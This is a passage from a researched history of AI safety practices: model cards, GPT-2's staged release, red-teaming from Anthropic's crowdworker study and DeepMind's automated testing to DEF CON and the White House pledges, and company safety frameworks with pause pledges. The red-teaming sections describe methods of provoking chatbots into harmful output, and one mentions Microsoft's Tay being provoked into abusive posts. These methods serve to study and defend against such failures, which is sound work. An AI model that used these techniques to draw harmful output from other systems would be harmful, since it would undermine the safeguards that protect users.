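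The substance is much weaker, both in the sparse cards on Hugging Face and in system cards that contain little information about training data and are hard to compare. Still, a 30,000-word system card contains a great deal that the public would otherwise never learn. Adoption is partial, and each company chooses which parts of the practice to follow.

Under competitive pressure, Google, OpenAI and xAI each failed at least once in 2025 to publish a model's documentation on time. Google and OpenAI eventually published their late documents, and by 2026 both were again issuing system or model cards for their leading models.

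Developers that skipped a card faced critical articles, an open letter and complaints from researchers, but no formal penalty. The criticism may have had some effect. Google's card for Gemini 2.5 Pro appeared a week after Nolan and Kahn's article, and xAI went from no card to an extensive one in about a year. But Google had already promised a card, and by the time xAI published its longer one, laws in California and the European Union had begun to require parts of the practice, so it is hard to attribute the changes to criticism alone.

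## Staged release from GPT-2 to open weights, 2019–2023

Staged release requires a developer to hold back a finished model, which is usually a greater burden than writing a model card. OpenAI tried it in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually coherent text. Over nine months it released four versions, from smallest to largest, and studied the risks along the way. A few other laboratories followed its example that year, but the practice did not become widespread. Developers instead kept their models on their own servers and sold access, or published the weights (the trained parameters) for anyone to download.

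### Nine months of GPT-2

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in the text of 8 million web pages. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters and could continue an opening sentence for several paragraphs. OpenAI announced the model on February 14, 2019, in *Better language models and their implications*, and released a technical paper and a 124-million-parameter version the same day. It withheld the full model, the training code and the dataset, fearing that people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others and automate spam. Press coverage described GPT-2 as "too dangerous to release", a phrase that does not appear in the announcement. OpenAI called its decision an experiment and admitted that it might be wrong. It knew that others could reproduce the model, but hoped to limit how many did so at first while the field discussed what to do.

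In February OpenAI had promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. MIT Technology Review describes staged release as a change of position in May, when OpenAI published a version with 355 million parameters. The company planned to release the whole family of models gradually, so that people could assess each model and its effects before the next one came out. It wanted to know how easily users could get coherent text from each size, how much human help that took, and how soon other groups would catch up. It also published about 250,000 samples from each model for researchers building detectors or looking for bias.

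The version with 774 million parameters followed in August. By then OpenAI had given four research institutions access to the larger models. Cornell University studied whether people believed the models' text, and the Middlebury Institute studied how extremists might use it. The University of Oregon developed tests for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin examined whether software could still detect the text after further training on a specialised subject. OpenAI's full report on the project, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), summarises its contract with these partners. They had to report every four weeks and submit manuscripts for a safety review 30 days before sending them to a publisher. OpenAI could block publication only on safety grounds.

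Research on GPT-2 produced some worrying findings. In one Cornell test, 72% of readers found its articles credible, against 83% for real *New York Times* articles, although a person had picked out the better GPT-2 samples. The Middlebury team trained GPT-2 further on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist texts and got usable propaganda for each ideology. OpenAI's own detector recognised about 95% of the largest model's output, but most of its alarms could still be false if few articles were synthetic. If 100 of 10,000 articles were synthetic and the detector judged 95% of each kind correctly, it would catch 95 synthetic articles but also flag 495 genuine ones. OpenAI thought a working system would need an accuracy of at least 99.9%.

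OpenAI nevertheless released the full model in November. Cornell's readers had given its text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, barely above the 6.72 for the August version, so the last step seemed to add little risk. OpenAI had also monitored online forums where people organise disinformation and harassment. It found some talk of misusing GPT-2, mostly from people with little technical skill, but no code or working scheme. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that such monitoring would miss governments and sophisticated criminals.

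OpenAI had said in August that a partner's findings or actual misuse could change its plans, but it never specified what result would stop the next release. It is therefore hard to tell whether the research guided its decisions. By November other groups had published larger models, and OpenAI continued its staged release partly to give the field a complete example of one.

### Prudence or publicity

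Language researchers were used to downloading each other's models. The day after the announcement, Howard (2019) reported in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* that academics in the field had reacted mostly negatively. Some said the model was nothing special and suspected OpenAI of seeking media attention. In a Twitter post reproduced by Packt Hub, the machine-learning researcher Anima Anandkumar accused OpenAI of spreading fear and obstructing reproducible science. Howard was more worried about the model than these critics were, and told a reporter that such models could drown out human speech online.

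Hugh Zhang made a detailed case for release in The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*. Zhang argued that society has to restrict destructive technologies such as nuclear weapons, but that deceptive ones lose most of their power once people know about them. In his view, Stalin could erase enemies from photographs because few people knew that photographs could be faked, while Photoshop has done limited harm because everyone knows what it does. Zhang also feared that other laboratories would copy OpenAI and end the open culture that had helped the field advance quickly. He accepted a short delay for some models if the developer committed to a release date.

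Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, replied in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* that the Photoshop comparison left out the problem of volume. A cheap text generator can fill a forum with invented supporters of any cause, and readers who know this still cannot tell which comments are real. That seems right, since suspicion does not restore a genuine discussion. Zelikman expected a copy of GPT-2 to appear within months anyway. He valued the decision to withhold the full model because it let the field practise arguing about release rules on a model with limited dangers before it had to deal with a worse one. The drawback of practising on a fairly harmless model is that people may conclude the warnings were exaggerated.

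The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, objected mainly to how OpenAI had handled the release. Journalists had tried the full model before outside researchers could, and OpenAI had published a list of general risks instead of a rigorous assessment. OpenAI had also borrowed the term "responsible disclosure" from computer security, where a researcher keeps a flaw secret until the software's maker has fixed it. The EFF pointed out that no manufacturer could fix the public's exposure to fake text, and that OpenAI had set no date for a full release. OpenAI addressed some of these complaints by bringing in research partners and eventually publishing the full model's weights.

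### Students copy the model

Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, trained a model the same size as GPT-2 for about a week on Google's hardware, as described in Leahy's *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*. Leahy intended to publish it in the summer of 2019 but decided against it after talking with other researchers. The copy was poor, with a perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) of 109 on a test of long passages, against 8.6 for GPT-2, according to Leahy's *Addendum: Evaluation of My Model*. Leahy still kept it private, because publishing even a weak copy would have undermined the case for caution.

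Two master's students at Brown University trained their own version of GPT-2 and published its weights after OpenAI's August release but before its final one. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues report in *OpenGPT-2* that the pair had no experience of language modelling, but their model matched GPT-2 on most tests and used computing time worth about $50,000. The students argued that withholding the original gave little protection because so many people could replicate it.

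They had adapted the code of Grover, a University of Washington model that both wrote and detected fake news. Its largest version cost $35,000 to train. Rowan Zellers, who led that work, wrote in The Gradient's *Why We Released Grover* that the team had published the smaller versions and shared the largest with more than 30 research groups that applied. He argued that people building defences needed to test them on the strongest available generator, while a serious propagandist could afford to train a bigger one. But he was unhappy that his team had invented its own rules for access, since the next laboratory might invent different ones.

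A delay protects the public only until somebody else releases an equivalent model. OpenAI held back GPT-2 for nine months, but a substitute was available before the nine months ended. Leahy's failed copy suggests that the delay did protect the public for some time. It could not have done so for much longer, because OpenAI had already published its method and copying the model mainly took money and patience. The cost soon fell too. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) reports that training a comparable model cost around $20 by 2024.

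### Why other developers did not keep it up

Staged release spread at first. Hugging Face held back some of its language models in 2019, and AI21 Labs released only a version of its model about as large as those already public. OpenAI also discussed publication rules with the Partnership on AI, whose members include companies and research groups, and the two began a joint project in June.

There was no agreed way to decide whether a model was too dangerous to publish. Solaiman and colleagues wrote that it was unclear how to compare even two models' potential for misuse. For example, Grover generated more believable news than GPT-2, but GPT-2's broader training might make it easier to misuse in other ways. OpenAI staged its releases by parameter count, which is easy to measure but only a rough guide to harm.

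OpenAI could not bind its rivals either. Before the announcement, it did not know whether or when other laboratories would publish similar systems, and afterwards it could seldom find out how far attempts to replicate GPT-2 had progressed. The Brown team also tried several times to reach GPT-2's creators with technical questions, without success. Varshney, Keskar and Socher (2019), in *Pretrained AI Models*, concluded that the social norms among developers made self-regulation inadequate.

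Norms in machine learning favoured publication. CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms* (2019) traces the expectation of openness to early leaders of the field, who deliberately created it so that others could check results and build on them. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a survey of machine-learning researchers, found that those who knew more about AI safety, or gave it higher priority, were more likely to favour an ethical review before publication. Support did not differ significantly between academics and industry researchers.

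### From closed to open

Irene Solaiman, lead author of OpenAI's report on GPT-2, later moved to Hugging Face, which funded her paper on how developers release models. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) arranged the release options that developers had by then on a scale with six levels.

| Level of access | What outsiders can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | See only what the developer chooses to show | Google's image generator Imagen |
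| Gradual or staged | Use more of the system as time passes | GPT-2 |
| Hosted | Type requests into the developer's own service | Midjourney |
| Cloud or API | Connect their own software to the model, and sometimes adapt it | GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | Run and modify the model themselves | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | Also examine the training data and other components | BLOOM |

Outsiders can study a model more thoroughly towards the open end of the scale, but the developer has less control over misuse. Staged release fits the scale awkwardly because it describes a change over time. GPT-2, for example, moved from the second level to the fifth.

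### Selling access through an interface

From June 2020, OpenAI offered access to GPT-3, its next language model, through an application programming interface (API) instead of publishing the weights. An API lets a customer's software send requests to a model on the developer's servers. OpenAI had already given some of its GPT-2 partners a similar interface as part of the 2019 experiment. Shevlane's *Structured access* (2022) presents the approach as a safer alternative to open release, though still at an early stage. The developer can set rules for use, watch for abuse and cut off customers who break the rules, none of which is possible once people have their own copies.

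An API also makes money. Withholding GPT-2 had brought OpenAI mostly criticism, but offering GPT-3 through an API let it charge for use and keep the weights from competitors. In the earlier formula, the cost to the developer, c, had fallen below zero. This is a clear example of fit-and-conform, and it changed the practice. OpenAI no longer promised to release the full model later, and outside researchers could not examine how the model worked. OpenAI still staged some of the ways people could use its products. Its image generator DALL·E 2, for instance, began as a hosted service and got an API seven months later.

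Solaiman found that closed and limited releases became more common after GPT-2, especially for the most powerful models from large companies. Zhang had feared this outcome, but the timing does not prove that OpenAI's example caused it. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger et al., 2023) attributes the restrictions to worries about both competition and misuse. When both motives lead to the same decision, outsiders can rarely tell them apart.

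### Stable Diffusion, LLaMA and Llama 2

Other developers saw closed models as a reason to build open ones. In 2022 Meta released OPT-175B, which Tech Policy Press describes as an open alternative to GPT-3. BigScience, a community of more than 1,000 researchers, built the language model BLOOM in public.

Stability AI planned a short staged release for its image generator Stable Diffusion that year, with a hosted service first and the weights later, but the weights leaked 12 days after the service opened. Solaiman estimates that serious research into a system's social effects takes at least weeks and sometimes years, so 12 days was not enough to learn much. People who run a model on their own computers can also switch off its content filters more easily than users of a hosted service.

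In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its language model LLaMA to researchers who applied for them. Solaiman warned that month that this kind of screening was unreliable, because researchers share files with colleagues and the developer cannot track it. LLaMA's weights were circulating publicly within about two weeks, and other groups soon built chatbots on them. Meta had been able to withdraw the public demo of its science model Galactica after three days of criticism because it hosted the demo, but a company cannot recall weights that thousands of people have copied.

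Meta released the next version, Llama 2, openly in July 2023, for commercial use as well as research. *Llama 2* (2023) argues that outside collaborators would make the models better and safer, and that expertise should not stay inside a few firms. It concedes that the field had not yet solved problems such as toxic output. By November, Seger and colleagues had listed eight organisations that had recently chosen to open-source large models. Two of them, Hugging Face and the Allen Institute for AI, had held back models in 2019.

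### Staged release at the end of 2023

Staged release met few of the six conditions that helped practices spread in the car, energy and nuclear industries. It had secure early support from OpenAI for nine months. But its benefit was almost impossible to measure, because the absence of visible misuse could mean either that the delay had worked or that GPT-2 had been fairly harmless from the start. No accident had demonstrated the need for caution. Its supporters were mainly safety researchers and a few laboratories, with no equivalent of the German farmers and turbine makers who earned a living from renewable power. No rule applied to all competitors, and the informal penalties fell on the company that withheld its model.

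Access through an interface also lacked most of these conditions, but it spread because developers profited from it. Private profit is not among the six conditions, although buyers' demand also did much to complete the adoption of airbags. A profitable safety practice may need far less outside help, but a company then has a reason to keep only the parts that make money.

By the end of 2023 most developers relied on testing and safeguards before release, according to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*. The article treats Anthropic's restriction of Claude Mythos Preview in 2026 as a return to withholding models. OpenAI sold access to GPT-4 and kept its weights private, while anyone who accepted Meta's licence could download Llama 2. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) recounts that Seger and colleagues still recommended staged release for the most capable models.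 However, each developer remained free to decide whether to follow that advice.

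## Red-teaming and the White House pledges, 2020–2026

AI developers took up red-teaming much more readily than staged release. According to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025), few people in AI had heard of the practice when OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, unless they had worked in the military or computer security. Within a year, more than 2,000 people had tried it at a hacker conference, 15 companies had promised the White House they would do it, and the president had ordered federal agencies to write guidelines for it.

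### From war games to chatbots

The idea of appointing someone to think like the opponent goes back hundreds of years, to warfare and religious disputes. By the 1960s the American military was using a "red team" to model the behaviour of the Soviet Union and a "blue team" to represent the United States, as Feffer, Sinha and colleagues recount in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024). Computer security specialists later borrowed the method, using red teams to imitate a realistic attacker and learn what that attacker would want and could do. Some warned against treating red-teaming as an audit, because people who think they are being audited share less about their weaknesses.

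AI developers had their own reasons to look for problems in advance. In 2016 Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after users provoked it into sending racist and sexual messages to more than 50,000 followers. The company had prepared for many kinds of abuse, but not this one. By 2021 researchers were paying people to provoke chatbots on purpose, and had published a collection of about 5,000 such conversations.

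### Crowdworkers, programs and experts

Anthropic ran a much larger exercise, which Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues describe in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022). The company paid 324 Americans, most of them from an online marketplace for small tasks, to try to make its models say harmful things. The testers held short conversations with the models, usually of up to four exchanges. At each turn the model offered two replies and the tester picked the more harmful one.

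Anthropic used those choices to train a separate model that scores how harmful a reply is. The scores were first used as a filter. The system wrote 16 replies and showed the tester only the two that scored as least harmful. Anthropic also used the scores to train the model itself to write replies that scored as less harmful.

The testers made 38,961 attempts and considered about 35% of them successful. Models trained on the scores became harder to provoke as they grew from 2.7 billion to 52 billion parameters, while the other kinds showed no such trend. The filtered models were the hardest to provoke at every size, though often because they evaded the question.

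The study acknowledges that its measurements were rough. Three reviewers re-rated a sample of the conversations, and agreement between their ratings and the testers' was only 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement. About 50 people produced 80% of the attempts, and some of them reused a single template because Anthropic paid by the task. Anthropic also did not know whether its testers could judge the accuracy of answers about explosives or drugs.

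*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang et al., 2022) describes how researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, used one language model to test another. The first model wrote 500,000 questions for a chatbot, and a classifier flagged 18,444 of the answers (3.7%) as offensive. The researchers then trained the question-writing model to draw offensive answers more often. One version succeeded more than 40% of the time, but 78% of its questions contained the same word, so it was repeatedly exploiting one weakness.

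Automation made it easy to test on a scale no group of people could match, and it found leaked training data and real telephone numbers as well as insults. Perez and colleagues proposed fixes such as removing certain examples from the training data, rewriting the chatbot's standing instructions and blocking some phrases. But a classifier can miss harms it has not been trained to recognise, and they presented the method as an addition to human testers.

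From August 2022, OpenAI recruited 41 outside researchers and professionals to test GPT-4, in fields such as chemistry, cybersecurity, nuclear risk, law and education, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *What is Red Teaming?* (2023). OpenAI started with a guess about where the greatest dangers lay, had the experts test those areas, and adjusted the plan as results came in. The experts tested early versions of the model and later ones with half-finished safeguards. OpenAI reduced many of the risks they found, acknowledged that some remained, and summarised the results in the system card.

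Microsoft, which was building GPT-4 into its Bing search engine, tested the model in two stages. More than 20 employees first explored the raw model without a fixed list of risks. More than 50 then tested Bing Chat in weekly rounds. They had a list of risks from the first stage but still found new problems, because many risks depend on the product around the model.

In 2023 Anthropic spent over 150 hours with biosecurity experts, who judged whether its model could help someone cause biological harm. They found that the model could sometimes supply detailed expert knowledge, and Anthropic used their findings to build tests it could repeat on later models. The company still called red-teaming "more art than science". By then the term covered both paid workers' attempts to get insults out of a chatbot and biologists' assessments of weapons risks.

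### The July 2023 pledges and the DEF CON exercise

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined in September, and Apple a year after the first group. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, set out the terms. The companies promised to:

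- test their models with internal and external red teams;
- share information about risks with each other and with governments;
- protect the weights of unreleased models;
- reward outsiders who report flaws;
- help people identify AI-generated sound and images;
- report publicly on what their models can do and where they fail;
- study risks to society;
- apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change.

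The red-teaming pledge was more specific than most of the others. Testers were to give significant attention to biological, chemical and radiological weapons, cyberattacks, the control of tools and physical equipment, models that copy themselves, and bias. The companies said they would keep to the commitments until regulation covered the same issues, but nobody set up a way to check whether they did.

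A month later the practice had its largest public trial, at the DEF CON hacker conference in Las Vegas. AI Village's *Generative Red Team Recap* traces the idea to the previous year's conference, where an organiser set up an image generator and showed visitors how to break it. The 2023 contest drew 2,244 people, who exchanged more than 165,000 messages with language models, according to the organisers' press release, *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages* (Business Wire). Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Stability AI supplied the models, and the White House science office took part. Participants were rewarded for getting past safeguards against false information, breaches of privacy and harm to society, according to OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024).

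CyberScoop reported that the event exposed wide gaps in the models' safeguards and that building a red-teaming industry would be difficult. The event had clear limits as a measurement and did more to make red-teaming familiar to officials and the public. Feffer and colleagues point out that participants could complete only one short task, and that testers in a hurry choose problems where they can succeed easily, which can leave the harder risks untested.

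In October 2023, President Biden's executive order on AI defined red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system", used the term eight times, and directed the Commerce Department and other agencies to develop guidelines for it. A UK government paper on safety processes for frontier developers also listed red-teaming among the measures that companies had accepted in July. President Trump rescinded Biden's order in January 2025 but left the companies' commitments in place.

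### Scoring the promises

Wang and colleagues turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on the pledges' own words, and scored all 16 companies on evidence published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every item. They agreed on 75.6% of the 480 decisions and settled the rest by discussing them with their co-authors. Companies met 53% of the indicators on average. OpenAI scored highest with 83% and Apple lowest with 13%.

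The average on red-teaming was 35%, although it was the practice that companies talked about most readily.

| Indicator | Companies credited | Which ones |
|---|---|---|
| Internal red-teaming that covers misuse, harm to society and national security | 7 of 16 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI |
| Organised red-teaming by outsiders | 8 of 16 | Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Scale AI, Stability AI |
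| Coverage of every risk area named in the pledge | 2 of 16 | Anthropic, OpenAI |

Undisclosed work counts as zero in this scheme. Wang and colleagues used only the companies' own publications, although the companies had promised to publish information only under the commitment on public reporting. Salesforce reported 19 internal exercises and two external ones but got no credit because it said too little about their scope and methods. Apple described tests by its own staff and by outsiders and also scored zero. The low scores therefore mean that the public cannot confirm the testing, but the companies may still have done it.

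The scoring was generous elsewhere. Cohere, Nvidia, Scale AI and Stability AI earned their credit for external red-teaming solely by taking part in the DEF CON exercise, and Scale AI's part was to build the platform. A contest at a conference falls well short of the "multi-faceted, specialized, and detailed" programme in the pledge. If those four companies had not received credit, only a quarter of the signatories would have passed.

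Companies scored worst on security for model weights, with an average of 17% in the paper's abstract and 22.9% in its results section. The difference is consistent with how Palantir is scored. In the results section it gets full marks by default because it is not known to build frontier models. If it gets zero instead, the average falls to 17%, and eleven companies have a score of zero. Secrecy about security is partly defensible, since a detailed description of a company's defences may help a thief.

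Points awarded by default also raised the overall average. Eight companies received all four points for labelling AI-generated sound and images, although their main models produce neither. If those 32 points are left out, the average drops from 53% to 50%.

### Does joining the Frontier Model Forum change a company?

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit industry association, in the same month as the first pledges. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. These six members had the six highest scores in the study, averaging 74.4%, compared with 40.7% for the other ten companies.

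At most a fifth of that gap is built into the scoring. Wang and colleagues counted the Forum as a channel for sharing information, so membership earned a company two of the 30 points, or 6.7 percentage points.

Membership in the Frontier Model Forum might improve companies' conduct. The Forum's staff interview safety experts at member companies, hold workshops and write up what works, as in *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*. Its *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* tries to sort out the differing terms and methods that companies use to evaluate models before release. A safety team that has to justify its budget can point to what other members do. But this is advice, which is much milder than the inspections that American nuclear utilities accept from INPO.

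The dates suggest that companies already doing red-teaming set up the Forum. DeepMind and Anthropic published their red-teaming studies in 2022, and OpenAI's experts were testing GPT-4 almost a year before the Forum existed. The members are also large companies that build the kind of model the pledges were written for, whereas Palantir, Salesforce and Adobe are mainly in other businesses.

Wang and colleagues also found that early signatories scored higher, with 69.0% for the July 2023 group and 44.6% for the September group. This adds little, because the July group consisted of the six present or future members and Inflection. Inflection, which never joined, scored 37%. One company is weak evidence, but its score suggests that signing early did not by itself produce good results.

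Comparing Amazon and Meta before and after they joined would be a better test, but the study scored each company only once. The ranking also depends on which questions are asked. IBM came first on the 2025 transparency index but scored below all six members in this study. Selection and size probably explain most of the members' overall lead and nearly all of their lead in red-teaming.

### Testing or reassurance

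Feffer and colleagues examined 104 research papers and six published exercises, including those for GPT-4, Bing Chat and DEF CON. They found no agreement on what red-teaming is, who should do it, what counts as success or what a company should report afterwards. Some teams looked for a specific danger and others for anything "harmful", and the time they had ranged from half an hour to months. Of the papers, 69 dealt only with harms that people judge differently, such as hate speech, and 19 only with harms that nobody would accept, such as leaking private data.

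In three of the six cases, companies published no examples of the harmful behaviour they had found. They often did not explain what they had fixed, and they never gave the full cost of the red-teaming. Feffer and colleagues concluded that offering such a loosely defined practice as the answer to every worry about a model "verges on security theater". A company can truthfully announce that it has red-teamed a product without saying whether the product passed.

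All six exercises found problems, but none led to a decision to withhold the model. This may be partly because employees have a conflict of interest and may never recommend stopping a release, while outsiders might recommend it but cannot enforce it. The sample somewhat overrepresents released models, because Feffer and colleagues found their cases in public reports, and a company that quietly shelved a dangerous model would be unlikely to publish a report about it.

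Their own evidence is also the best defence of red-teaming. In every case, it uncovered harmful behaviour that more systematic tests seemed to have missed. Microsoft makes a similar case from experience in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), while conceding "a healthy dose of skepticism" about current efforts. Its testers try to imitate real attacks on a finished product instead of testing only the model. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, published six months later, still found that most efforts looked narrowly for technical faults in models and neglected the systems around them. Microsoft's account shows that a company can work more broadly, though Microsoft is describing its own work.

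Another reply is that the variety matters less than it seems, because security teams have long adapted one method to different systems. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) presents AI red-teaming as a specialised branch of this older practice. That may reassure an engineer, but a customer or an official who reads that a model "underwent red-teaming" still needs to know whether a biologist tested it for six months or a volunteer for half an hour.

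### The search for a common standard

Even companies with long experience of red-teaming requested concrete guidance when the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the agency in charge of the guidelines under Biden's order, asked for comments. *Response to NIST RFI* (2024), from the policy institute IAPS, asked the agency to define the different types of red-teaming and distinguish between them. Feffer and colleagues listed questions for testers to answer before, during and after an exercise, such as which version of the model they are testing, what danger they are testing for, what would count as success, who must fix the problems, and who will see the report.

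Japan's AI Safety Institute published a guide to red-teaming methods in September 2024. Work on an international standard, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 7*, began in April 2025. It is meant to cover definitions, how to choose risks and how to conduct an exercise for any kind of AI system. In August 2026 the German standards body DIN still listed it as a project in *Artificial intelligence*. Red-teaming spread through the industry before it had what transition studies call a dominant design, whereas in Geels's phases the design normally settles first.

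Because red-teaming has no standard, readers may be unable to compare two companies' models even when both report a thorough exercise. Companies can also easily adopt the practice in name only, since even a very small exercise can be called red-teaming.

### Red-teaming in 2026

By 2026 red-teaming was an ordinary part of frontier development. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) describes it as built into how governments and leading companies evaluate AI. It also finds that current practice covers only narrow areas of risk, those that are easy to measure, that regulators ask about or that have already caused public controversy.

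Wang and colleagues' evidence ends three weeks before Biden's order did, so it can't show whether companies carried on without government encouragement. This is especially hard to determine for companies that publish little, as the dispute over xAI's testing of Grok 4 showed.

Red-teaming is common enough among frontier developers to be close to an industry norm, but outsiders can confirm far too little of it for it to fully qualify as one. Whether the practice will last is mostly untested, because no frontier developer is publicly known to have given up a valuable release over what a red team found. The pledges carried no penalty for skipping red-teaming. Later laws on testing, and agreements that let evaluators work inside companies, go further than the pledges.

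### Why it spread further than staged release

Large technology companies such as Google, Microsoft and Nvidia already had internal red teams, staff paid to break into systems, by the time Wang and colleagues looked. The companies could extend this work to language models without having to justify it, because in computer security, companies are expected to look for their own faults before release, whereas staged release had gone against the habits of machine learning.

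Red-teaming also improved the product. Anthropic used its testers' data to make its models better behaved, and Microsoft's engineers used weekly rounds to find what to fix next. A chatbot that insults customers or gives out a stranger's telephone number embarrasses its maker, so the developer's own share of the harm, s, is high. By contrast, OpenAI got little in return for the nine-month delay of staged release.

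Red-teaming could also be cheap. Anthropic paid most of its testers between $7.50 and $9.50 for five conversations. At those rates, pay for all 38,961 attempts would have totaled roughly $58,000 to $74,000, a trivial sum for a frontier developer. Expert testing costs more and can last six or seven months, but it runs alongside other work on the model. OpenAI's specialists, for example, were trying out safeguards while engineers were still building them.

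Timing also helped. The 2022 studies of crowdworker and automated red-teaming came out before ChatGPT made chatbots a political issue, so when officials wanted something to ask for in 2023, companies already had a practice with published methods and a reassuring military name. Hackers, academics, security firms and the White House could all support red-teaming for their own reasons. GPT-2 had caused less public concern and attracted a narrower coalition.

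Above all, red-teaming did not require any company to stop a launch. It spread by fit-and-conform, and companies adopted the testing for faults but gave testers no authority over launches. In 2019, OpenAI held back a model without saying what evidence would make it hold back longer. By 2023, developers were collecting far more evidence, but most still had not said which results would prevent a release.

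## Safety frameworks and pause pledges, 2023–2026

A safety framework is a company's published policy on what it will do if its models become dangerous. It links test results to stronger safeguards, and often includes a pause pledge, which sets conditions for holding back a release or stopping work on a model. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, and by March 2025 twelve companies had one. Anthropic dropped its pause pledge in February 2026, and that summer a panel of reviewers concluded that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened theirs.

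### From threshold to safeguard

A company identifies a capability that could lead to a catastrophe, such as the ability to help an amateur make a weapon, and sets a threshold for it. The company tests new models against that threshold and promises certain safeguards for any model that reaches it. In a post explaining the third version of its policy, Anthropic (2026) calls these promises "if-then" commitments. A company can make them before the danger exists, when keeping them does not yet mean delaying a finished product.

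One of Anthropic's thresholds concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reached it if it could "significantly help" people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain these weapons and use them. METR, the research non-profit that introduced the idea of such policies, includes this threshold in its comparison, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

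When Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet for biological risks, it measured how much the model helped novices, whether it could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen, and how well it did on a public biology benchmark. From October 2024, Anthropic had to make a case that a model was far enough below the threshold for a stricter set of safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), or else apply them.

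ASL-3 covers misuse of the model and theft of its weights. In the version history of its policy, Anthropic (2026) described four planned layers of defence against misuse. The company would vet customers who needed looser safeguards, run classifiers that block dangerous requests and answers as they appear, analyse conversations more thoroughly afterwards, and quickly patch new ways around these defences. To protect the weights, it planned to require more than one person's approval for access and to plant fake weights as bait for thieves.

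Anthropic switched on ASL-3 safeguards for the relevant models in May 2025. The company says its models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low, but that passing them does not show the risk is high. It also supported a long laboratory trial, but says the results were ambiguous, partly because more powerful models come out before such studies finish. In doubtful cases, Anthropic has applied the safeguards as a precaution.

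OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two thresholds for each kind of danger. A model that reaches "High" needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. If OpenAI lacked adequate safeguards for a Critical model, it would have to stop developing the model, and this requirement makes the framework a pause pledge.

### From one company to twelve

Anthropic hoped that its policy would start a "race to the top" in which companies competed to have better safeguards. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks, and METR compared the three companies' policies in August 2024. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to publish frameworks, and four more joined later.

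Most of the growth happened in a short period. MLex's *More companies publishing frontier AI safety frameworks, report shows* (2025) summarises an international expert report that found the number of companies with frameworks more than doubled during 2025, to at least 12. But METR had already counted 12 in March 2025, and it counted 12 again in December. In March 2026, Williams and Freund also counted Anthropic and 11 others in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

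Searches in early December 2026 found no total newer than METR's twelve. The best later evidence is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which examined nine leading developers that summer. Five had frameworks, and all five were already in METR's count. Companies have kept revising their frameworks; METR's *Published company policies*, for example, lists a version 3.4 of Anthropic's.

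Twelve of the twenty companies that signed the Seoul commitments have published frontier safety frameworks. According to METR's index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, IBM has only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung has published a framework for on-device AI. The other six signatories have published nothing similar: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu (now Z.ai).

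Chinese developers adopted their own AI Safety Commitments in December 2024. These mirror the Seoul commitments, according to an analysis by Carnegie, a think tank, that METR cites. But they did not lead to similar frameworks. None of METR's twelve companies is Chinese, and in 2026 the Future of Life Institute found no framework from Alibaba, DeepSeek or Z.ai. One of the institute's reviewers called the commitments signed by companies without frameworks "generic and used only as a reference".

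Nearly all the leading American developers have safety frameworks, while none of the main Chinese ones do. Chinese developers do work under binding national laws and technical standards, which the institute described to its reviewers to make the comparison fairer. But an outsider cannot learn from these laws what test result would make DeepSeek hold back a model.

The twelve frameworks also differ in what they cover. In METR's comparison, all twelve describe safeguards for released models, but only nine set capability thresholds and seven commit the company to drawing out a model's full abilities during tests. Nine include conditions for halting a release, and eight include conditions for halting development. Six companies have both kinds (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and the Emirati company G42), and Cohere has neither. At the end of 2025, eleven of the twelve frameworks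 contained some form of pause pledge.

### Scoring the promises of twelve companies

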